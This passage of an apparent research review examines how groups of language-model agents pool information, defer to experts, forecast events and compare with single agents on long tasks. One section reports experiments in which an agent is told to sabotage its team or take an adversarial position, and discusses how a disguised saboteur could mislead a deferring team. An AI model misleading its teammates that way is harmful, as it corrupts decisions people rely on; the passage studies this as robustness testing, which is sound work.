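These gains are very large for such a small change, but HiddenBench makes the procedure look better than it is. An agent on a typical task has about four shared facts and one private one. If it states two to four different facts over two rounds, it will include the private one 40% to 80% of the time even if it picks at random. The four server agents from the payment example would each have thousands of log entries and would need to know which one mattered.

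The leading option in a HiddenBench discussion is also nearly always wrong, because the shared facts favour a wrong answer by design. Asking everyone to argue against the leading option is therefore bound to look useful. If the shared facts had favoured the right answer, the same request might have led the group to reject it.

Imel and colleagues demonstrate this weakness with a note-taking rule that keeps the facts stated by the fewest agents in a discussion. The rule works very well on HiddenBench because the private facts are always the helpful ones. The researchers then wrote 60 new decision problems and varied which agents knew which facts, without changing the facts' wording. Models that read the rule's notes were right 90% to 97% of the time when the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, as in HiddenBench, but 18% to 40% of the time when this was reversed. Averaged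 over all arrangements, the rule did no better than keeping facts at random. A procedure that succeeds on HiddenBench therefore still needs testing on problems where the private facts are misleading.

More elaborate procedures do better still on HiddenBench. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use a controller that tracks the agents' stated beliefs and decides after each message who speaks next and what to ask for. For example, it may ask the agent that has said least for a new fact. Across 15 models, a controller with fixed rules reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for discussion in a fixed order. Removing the requests to quieter agents lowered accuracy the most. The controlled groups also beat agents that had all the facts, which averaged 73.1%, but those agents answered without discussion and so used much less computation.

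### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Anthropic ran its own hidden-profile test in August 2026. Groups of four agents voted on which of two options to choose in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group chose the better option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time.

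Anthropic concludes that performance "scales with model intelligence", but Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning ability reliably predicts how well groups of that model perform. Li and colleagues' best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion, and a version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points below its own full-information score. Babu and colleagues' results also suggest that general ability helps only a little. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy with all the facts rose from 35.9% to 86.2%, but accuracy after ordinary discussion rose only from 18.5% to 29.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model from 2026, scored 95.4% with all the facts and 43.1% after discussion.

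These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic compared its own models with one another, while Li and colleagues compared models from four companies. Differences in training between companies could easily hide a trend among each company's own models. Mythos 5 is also newer than any model Li and colleagues tested, and may have an ability those models lacked. But the trend in Anthropic's results depends largely on Mythos 5, since the other models Anthropic tested all scored between 17% and 36%.

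The two tests also differ in ways that make their scores hard to compare:

| | HiddenBench | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Three or four | Two |
| Score | Share of agents that are right | Share of groups with a majority for the right option |
| Best group score | 67.1% | About 85% |
| One agent with all the facts | 80.7% on average | Nearly 100% |

If four agents each choose between two options by tossing a coin, at least three will choose the right one 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). Most of Anthropic's models were close to this level or below it, and the average HiddenBench group was also close to guessing. The tasks may differ in difficulty too. Anthropic describes private knowledge that should be decisive, so an agent may be able to recognise its importance. In the evacuation problem, no agent can recognise the importance of what it knows until it hears from another. Anthropic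 doesn't give its prompts or the length of the discussions, either of which could affect the results as much as the choice of model.

The most useful next experiment would be to run Mythos 5 on HiddenBench. Until somebody does, Anthropic's result is good evidence that a current model can solve many hidden profiles without a special procedure, but weak evidence that better models in general will. Mythos 5 groups also failed about one in seven episodes that a single agent with all the facts would almost certainly have got right, so it makes sense to try giving one agent all the facts first where that is possible.

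### When one agent knows best

Pappu and colleagues studied teams in which one member has the whole answer, unlike in a hidden profile, where every member has a piece of it. They used two exercises from organisational psychology, NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, in which a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster. The error is the sum of each item's distance from its correct position, so an item ranked third that should be first adds two. In another exercise, Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the shared information favours the wrong one.

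One agent in each team of four received the experts' information about every item. The team discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the team was told which agent was the expert and instructed to start from that agent's ranking and avoid compromise. In other tests, all four agents had the experts' information.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Team with one named expert | Team of four experts |
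|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Performance fell when one expert was grouped with three agents that knew less. Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself did not cause the loss. Telling the agents who the expert was made hardly any difference in the two survival exercises, though it helped somewhat in the election. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with research on human teams, which usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is. The agents ran on two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer agents may defer to experts more readily.

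Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the researchers named as the expert an agent that had answered the question correctly, so the expert could change with every question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member overall | At least one member right |
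|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

On the study's benchmarks, teams that did not know who their expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an imaginary team that always picks a member who is right, if it has one. These results don't support the wording of the study's best-known finding, that teams fall this far short of their expert even when they know who it is. With the expert named, the shortfall against the imaginary team was 4% to 24%. Compared with their best member overall, which is the standard most customers would use, teams with a named expert did better on four benchmarks and half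 a point worse on the other.

The researchers could name the right expert for each question only because they had the answers, which a user who needed a team would not have. When the expert wasn't named, the teams did worse than their best member on all five benchmarks, though usually by only one or two points, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions. The survival exercises are therefore better evidence that agents fail to follow a known expert, and the benchmarks are better evidence that a team of unequal models gains little over its best member.

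### The habit of compromise

To find out why the survival teams ignored their experts, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what the agents said in each discussion. In one discussion, the agents disagreed about where to rank a portable heater. The expert refused to move it up, explaining that the team would be on the sunlit side of the moon in suits with their own temperature control. Another agent acknowledged the points on both sides and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

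Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to their expert, with a correlation of 0.55 in the moon exercise and 0.69 in the election. Teams whose members deferred more had smaller errors (−0.44 and −0.68). The pattern in Lost at Sea was similar but not statistically significant. These correlations don't show that compromise caused the errors, because an expert that explained itself badly, for instance, could have led to both more compromise and a worse ranking.

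Pappu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by varying the instructions. They used an automatic method to search for the prompt that gave the moon teams the lowest error, and it produced one telling agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This prompt reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, about two thirds of the way to the expert's own 13.6. Agents can evidently be made to defer, but the other three members contribute nothing if the team just copies the expert.

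Knowing who knows what may help more when knowledge is spread across the group. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* cites research on people showing that groups coordinate better when members know who has which expertise. Pappu and colleagues ran a version of the election exercise as an ordinary hidden profile, in which each agent knew about a different candidate. Telling the team who knew about whom cut its excess error over a fully informed agent from 66% to 17%, and the remaining 17% could not be distinguished from zero. The same help made little difference in the survival exercises.

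### Deferring to experts and resisting bad members

Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, while the others had only their general knowledge. The teams' errors barely rose. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise, which weakens an expert's influence, also weakens a saboteur's.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Each condition had only three runs, and the researchers didn't compare teams that compromised a lot with teams that compromised little. The worst possible ranking would put oxygen at or near the bottom, which any of these models would recognise as absurd. A saboteur also has only one of the four votes in the final decision.

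Groups are not always so robust. Li and colleagues told one agent in some HiddenBench groups to take an adversarial, dissenting position. This agent was not trying to sabotage the group, but it changed the results a great deal with both models. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose groups had been doing well on those tasks, but rose from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1, whose groups had been agreeing too early.

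Whether a team should defer depends on how often its supposed expert is a real one. Suppose a team's own ranking of the 15 items would have an error of 30, a real expert's ranking has an error of 15, and a saboteur posing as an expert submits the correct order reversed, which has an error of 112. If a proportion *q* of named experts are real, complete deference gives an average error of

15*q* + 112(1 − *q*)

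This is below 30 only if *q* is above about 85%. If the impostor were only mediocre, with an error of 45, deferring would give a lower error whenever more than half of the named experts were real. As with the lying scout, a track record would let a team defer more safely. To test the trade-off directly, researchers could name the saboteur as the expert, give it a ranking that looks sensible, and see whether the teams that follow real experts most closely are also the easiest to mislead.

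## Forecasting tournaments: group judgement scored against events

The experiments on debate and divided information used questions whose answers were already known, often from published benchmarks that the models might have seen in training. In forecasting, the answer does not exist yet when the group commits to a forecast, so the agents cannot have memorised it. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, gives this as the reason FutureEval, its benchmark for AI forecasters, resists contamination. The event that later settles the question is also an externally validated outcome, unless the forecast influences what happens.

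Researchers can easily lose this protection when they return to old questions. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, saved what web search services returned while questions were still open. After the events, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions and told the services to leave out pages published after the forecast date. One service's filtered results still practically revealed the outcome of 92% of the questions. For example, a site may turn a match preview into a match report without changing the date. A model's error with these results was about a third of its error with the results saved before the events.

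### Scoring a probability

Suppose the shop's four agents put the chance of another disk failure this month at 80%. Neither outcome would prove them right or wrong, so forecasters use scores that they can average over many questions. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

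Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The Brier score can never exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so one rash forecast can ruin a good average.

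Exaggeration does not pay under either score. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports *r*, it expects a Brier score of

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when *r* is 0.7.

A good score requires both calibration and resolution. A group is calibrated if events it forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. It has resolution if it gives different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. If updates cause 80 of every 100 server failures, a group that knows this and gives the update an 80% probability every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Its judgements track the truth no better than those of a group that always blames the update.

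### Average error minus spread

Averaging has a guaranteed benefit under the Brier score. Let *m* be the mean of the members' forecasts. Each member's error, *pᵢ* − *y*, equals (*pᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*), and squaring it gives

(*pᵢ* − *m*)² + (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*pᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *y*)

Over the whole group, the last term averages to zero, because the members' deviations from their own mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

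(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the average forecast is the members' average squared error minus their spread.

Suppose three agents forecast a disk failure with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the disk fails. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.070. Their mean forecast is 0.767 and the variance of their forecasts is 0.016, so the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.070 − 0.016 = 0.054.

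The group did better than its average member, as it must whenever the members differ. But it did worse than two of its three members, and its error was more than five times that of the best. To beat the best member, the spread would have to exceed 0.060, the gap between the average member's error and the best member's.

The average of a group's forecasts can be more accurate than every member over a series of questions if the members make their mistakes on different questions. Suppose that two events both happen, and that one agent gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 while another gave them 0.5 and 0.9. Each agent has an average squared error of 0.13, but their mean forecast is 0.7 for both events, with a squared error of only 0.09. This benefit mostly disappears when the agents' errors are highly correlated.

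Disagreement does not by itself make a group more accurate, though. If the agent that forecast 0.6 in the first example had forecast 0.3, the spread would have more than quadrupled and the group's error would have doubled to 0.111.

### Forecasters that read one another

Deliberation seems to make human forecasters more accurate. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether it also helps language models, using 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models worked in groups of three, and each first forecast the question separately. Each model then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and gave a new forecast. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

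Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question and either gave all three to every member or divided them among the members. The table shows average log loss.

| Group | Information | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
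| Mixed models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups with shared information improved by about 4%, which means the typical probability they gave to what actually happened rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. Groups of copies also had a second chance to think but did not improve, so the second chance is probably not what helped the mixed groups.

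The evidence for the gain is weak. Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons and did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment multiplies each p-value by four, which raises 0.017 to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a difference between mixed groups and copies looks stronger. With shared information, mixed groups improved by 0.020 and copies worsened by the same amount. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

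The study also provides little evidence about pooling facts, although testing this was one of its aims. The background information, which Gemini had summarised from Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve the models' first forecasts, so members had little of value to pass on. Members also had only one round of reading and revising, so a longer or more structured discussion might do better or worse.

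In the "before" column, mixed groups led groups of copies by 0.024 with shared information and by 0.042 with divided information, though Schneider and Schramm did not test this result. All three models took part equally in both kinds of group, so better members cannot explain the lead. Taking the median across different models may have improved the forecasts at least as much as letting the models read one another.

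### Investigating a disagreement

When one agent forecasts 30% and another 70%, they may have found different facts, or one may have made a mistake. An average splits the difference without finding out. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that looks into the disagreement first:

1. Ten agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability with its reasoning.
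2. A supervisor agent reads the reasoning and identifies the points in dispute.
3. It runs its own searches to settle them, for instance by looking up how often similar events have happened.
4. It gives an updated forecast and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the update replaces the mean of the ten forecasts. Otherwise the mean stands.

Alur and colleagues tested this supervisor against simpler methods on ForecastBench. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate.

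| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent's forecast | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |

Models that only read the forecasts did worse than the plain mean because, according to Alur and colleagues, they gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor that searched beat the mean, but unlike the other two, it also fell back on the mean whenever it was unsure, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from searching.

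The supervisor's lead over the mean is also small, at 0.0015. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single randomly chosen forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199, so chance alone moved that baseline by more than the supervisor's lead. Single forecasts vary more than averages do, so this doesn't rule out a real advantage for the supervisor, but it is a reason for caution.

Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so Alur and colleagues pushed the mean forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%. This cut the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging and the supervisor produced together. The correction doesn't require a group, since a user could apply it to one agent's forecast.

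The full system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench to within statistical error. It did worse than market prices on a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the traders' collective forecast.

### The tournaments of 2026

Metaculus compares AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with a panel of professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against a team of ten professionals, where zero would be a tie. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the gap and p-value imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result doesn't show that the teams are equal. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of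 the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

The best bots have improved considerably. Their team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The bots competed as a team every time, so the rise comes from better members rather than from grouping, though some of it may be due to luck in the choice of questions and opponents.

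A larger team of all 274 bots did much worse, scoring −12.08 in the summer, slightly below the best bots of 2024. The error-and-spread identity may explain this, even though Metaculus uses a different score. Adding weak members raises the average error, and their extra disagreement may not make up for it. Most of the benefit of using such a team comes from knowing which ten bots to pick, which requires a record of past forecasts checked against events.

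AI systems have also started to win open competitions. In September 2026 they finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of the strongest systems have models from different companies investigate parts of a question and debate the answer, but according to the article, it is unclear whether such techniques are decisive. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. The Cup shows that some AI systems forecast well, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether they do so because they group models together.

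The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) describes recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head contests. Its author, a forecaster, works with Preseen, one of the competing startups, and so has an interest in the opposite view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a stronger claim, because its benchmark uses superforecasters as the standard. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the best systems may be repackaging market prices instead of forecasting independently. It cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the dispute too. But its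 objection matters for judging groups, because a team of agents that copies a market will be about as accurate as the market through the traders' skill rather than its own.

One way to check for copying is to hide the market price from the agents and see whether a blend of their forecast and the price beats the price alone. Alur and colleagues found that it did on their harder set of questions. The market had a Brier score of 0.111, their system 0.126, and a blend with about one third of the weight on the system 0.106. The system's forecasts therefore seem to have contained information that the price did not. However, the questions had already resolved when the system searched for news about them, and leaked outcomes would improve the blend just as independent insight would. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained some leaked information. On ForecastBench,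 their most pessimistic allowance for leakage barely changed the score.

### Four models against a market

Tao and colleagues avoided leaks by giving the models only search results that the researchers had saved. Their benchmark has 150 questions from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and 144 had settled when they scored the forecasts. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and kept market prices out of the evidence. The scores below are for the last forecast before each event.

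| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Median of the four models | 0.215 |
| Market price | 0.176 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |

The four models' individual scores average about 0.225, so by the identity their spread was only about 0.006, which means a model was typically about eight percentage points from the group's mean. Averaging lowered the group's score by that 0.006, which matched its best member but was still 0.043 worse than the market's. Blending the group's forecasts with the market price did not help. Even with 80% of the weight on the price, the blend scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone.

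The four-model mean was as well calibrated as the market and would have looked like a good forecaster if scored on calibration alone. But it had only about half the market's resolution, meaning it was much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

The models also agreed more as each event approached, but their mean forecast hardly changed in accuracy. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, for instance, all four models shifted towards predicting no rise in interest rates because they kept stressing softer inflation in their notes. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates.

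In 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, combined forecasts from twelve language models and found them about as accurate as those of a human crowd. It covered just 31 questions, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and its models are now long out of date. The identity suggests that if these unimpressive models disagreed widely, averaging could have removed enough error for the group to match the human crowd even if a typical model could not. The four models of 2026 disagreed much less, at least when they all read the same evidence, so averaging could remove much less error.

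That last condition may be the one to change. Tao and colleagues told Gemini the outcomes and had it examine the cases in which the models did much worse than the market. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. A model's classification of its own and other models' errors is not strong evidence, but a direct comparison of search services supports the finding. Switching the service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed from one another by only 0.027. About four in five of the web addresses appeared in only one service's results. A group whose members search in different places might therefore gain more than a group of different models reading the same pages. Tao and colleagues did not test a group that searched in different places, and the experiments on divided information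 give some reason to doubt that its members would share what they alone had found.

### Beyond short-range questions

The tournaments test short-range forecasts, which are only some of the judgements people want from a group of agents. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead, and all the questions in Tao and colleagues' benchmark close within 14 days. In forecasts over several years, early mistakes can compound and the past is a poorer guide. No record of competent AI forecasters is long enough to show how well they do over such periods.

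Organisers also choose questions that will have a clear yes-or-no answer. Of Tao and colleagues' 150 questions, 109 were about sports and culture. Good Judgment argues that many of ForecastBench's questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the ones its clients want advice on, which concern new geopolitical situations with little data.

Forecasts of unlikely disasters are especially hard to test. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a group puts it at 0.1%. The group is wrong by a factor of ten, which could be ruinous for an insurer, but its expected Brier score rises by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. No tournament with a few hundred questions could detect so small a difference. Tao and colleagues left out every question that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, to keep questions that were still uncertain.

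Decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts. The shop wants to know whether the disk will fail this month, but also whether having an engineer replace a cable would change that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The gap has probably narrowed since, but the institute has not yet released its next benchmark results.

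Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell the shop whether replacing a cable helps. If engineers mostly replace cables on servers that are already in trouble, a group could correctly predict more failures after a replacement than without one, even though replacing the cable helps. Ordinary tournament scores would not reveal this problem, because they measure how well a group predicts what happens, not how well it predicts the effect of its advice. To test the latter, the shop would have to replace the cable on some servers chosen at random, leave the others alone, and compare the difference in failures with the difference the group had forecast.

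## Controlled comparisons of agent teams with single agents on long tasks

Many companies build teams of agents for long jobs, such as researching a market or repairing a program, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Researchers compare teams with single agents by counting how many of these jobs each completes. A team usually uses more computation, so a comparison that ignores this will favour the team.

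### What extra computation does on its own

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of repairing a program, and a reliable set of tests shows whether the repair works. If three agents each try once, independently, and submit any repair that passes, they will succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), more than twice the rate of one agent trying once. A single agent with three independent attempts would also succeed 66% of the time, so coordination has added nothing.

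*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) cites one such unmatched comparison, in which a team of Claude models beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. The paper notes that teams can provide useful additional computation, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from working together.

A fair comparison lets the single agent use as much compute as the team, whether for longer reasoning or for several attempts. *PACE* (2026) pools hundreds of published comparisons. Teams scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single model that answered once, and did better in 37% of 358 comparisons. Against single models that sampled several answers, they scored 5.1 points lower and did better in 24% of 360. About half of the 358 comparisons come from one study, and giving every study equal weight reduces the 3.2-point deficit to one point.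 The pooled results are therefore better evidence that teams have no general advantage than that they perform worse.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. All systems had the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Single agents matched or beat the teams, except when they could no longer make good use of the material they were given. The size of the token budget also mattered in results from Tran and Kiela, cited in *PACE*. Teams led by 7.7 points at 100 thinking tokens, where the limit cut the single agent's reasoning short, but trailed by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000.

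### Six kinds of long task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tests tasks in which agents have to act, observe the result and adjust. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five ways to organise the work:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
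- Centralised: a lead agent directs three others for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- Decentralised: three agents hold three rounds of discussion and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also message one another.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since surpassed all nine. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

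| Task | Single | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Every team design did better than a single agent at financial analysis and worse on the planning task, where the best team, the hybrid, completed only 35%. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work (66%) and web research (35%). Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

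The agents' logs suggest why the results differ so much. To analyse a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and often doesn't search widely enough. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the right place and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

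### Unequal budgets and spreading errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gave every system the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. That budget would give the single agent about 670 tokens per turn. The hybrid team would have about 110, which leaves little room for planning.

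Other figures in the paper suggest that the budgets were not equal. The single agents had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid teams, but the two completed almost the same share of tasks (46.6% and 45.2%), so the hybrid teams must have used nearly five times as many tokens. By the same calculation, centralised teams used about three times as many as single agents. If so, the teams failed at planning despite using more computation, which strengthens the evidence against them on those tasks. Their success in finance is less convincing, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed some of the gap.

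The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, taken from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

The current version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers 260 configurations, up from 180 in an earlier version. In its data, error amplification does little to explain which systems succeed. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts success from features of the model, the task and the team. Neither error amplification (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was significant. Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.02), but not after correcting for testing 19 terms at once.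 The researchers attribute the differences between designs mainly to coordination overhead, but the evidence for this also stops being significant once the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related.

Lead agents seemed to catch some mistakes. Single agents left out something they had already established at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for centralised teams, which also contradicted themselves less. But centralised teams completed no more tasks than single agents overall (46.3%).

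### Whether good agents outgrow teams

According to the paper, its most robust finding is that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The title of a later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, comes from this claim.

The regression supports the claim less firmly than the paper suggests. The term that stays significant shows only that systems generally do better on tasks where a single agent does well. A separate term measures whether extra agents help less on those tasks, and its p-value rises to 0.105 after allowing for related results.

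The paper also reports that the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%), all from the software and command-line tasks. Chance could account for much of this. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%. If the single agent scores 55% on its 20 tasks by chance, the team will usually look worse, and if it scores 35%, the team will usually look better. The rule would then appear to hold about three times in four, even though the team made no difference.

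In web research tests on newer models, the best team beat a single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with each of two Gemini 3.0 models. The regression had correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but for all three newer models it predicted the hybrid, which never came first. A developer would learn more from trying two or three designs on a sample of the actual work than from the regression.

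### When more agents help

Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. His classification, which Fortuna and Bertalanič apply to language models, helps to explain these differences.

| Kind of task | What the group needs | More agents help if |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | One right answer | The group can recognise it |
| Compensatory | A good average of estimates | Their errors cancel out |
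| Additive | As many separate finds as possible | They search in different places |
| Conjunctive | Success at every step | They prevent more mistakes than they add |

On disjunctive tasks, a larger team is more likely to contain a right answer, but the voting experiments showed that a vote often fails to select it. Mixing models didn't solve this. The best team of five different models averaged 83.2% across five benchmarks, while its strongest member alone averaged 86.8%.

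Compensatory tasks should suit averaging, but only if the agents' errors differ. If *b* is the error that all samples from a model share on a question, and σ² is the variance of the rest, then the average of *N* estimates has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ² ÷ *N*

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten. Error shared across agents made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduces only the remaining 13%. Averaging five estimates therefore leaves about 90% of the squared error, and averaging a million still leaves about 87%. A team of 30 came within a factor of ten of the reference answer on 33.4% of the problems, compared with 31.6% for a single agent.

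Five models from different developers did much better. The average of their estimates had 26% less error than a typical member's estimate and was more accurate than the best member's. About a quarter of the reference answers looked implausible, but removing them did not change the main pattern.

Handovers make teams more likely to fail at conjunctive tasks, in which every step must be right. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job about 60% of the time. If ten agents do one step each, and each of the nine handovers has a 2% chance of a misunderstanding, the rate falls to about 50%. The Minecraft plans are close to this case. Teams can avoid some of the loss by dividing a job only where its parts are independent. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh and Salakhutdinov, 2026), a manager first works out which subtasks depend on which, then assigns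 them to agents that can work in parallel. This design beat strong single agents by 3.4% to 25.5% on desktop and web tasks. It also finished one set of long web tasks about 1.5 times as fast, which may justify a team even when a single agent would do the work equally well.

### A condition for beating one agent on the same budget

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when a team should beat a single agent that has the same total budget. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each agent is only slightly better than chance. Let μ be an agent's edge, meaning its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. A majority of three independent agents has an edge of

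(3μ − μ³) ÷ 2

which is about 1.5μ when μ is small. Now suppose that the three agents are right or wrong together with probability ρ, and that a proportion γ of each agent's edge survives when the lead agent reads its message. The majority then multiplies the edge by about

γ × (ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ))

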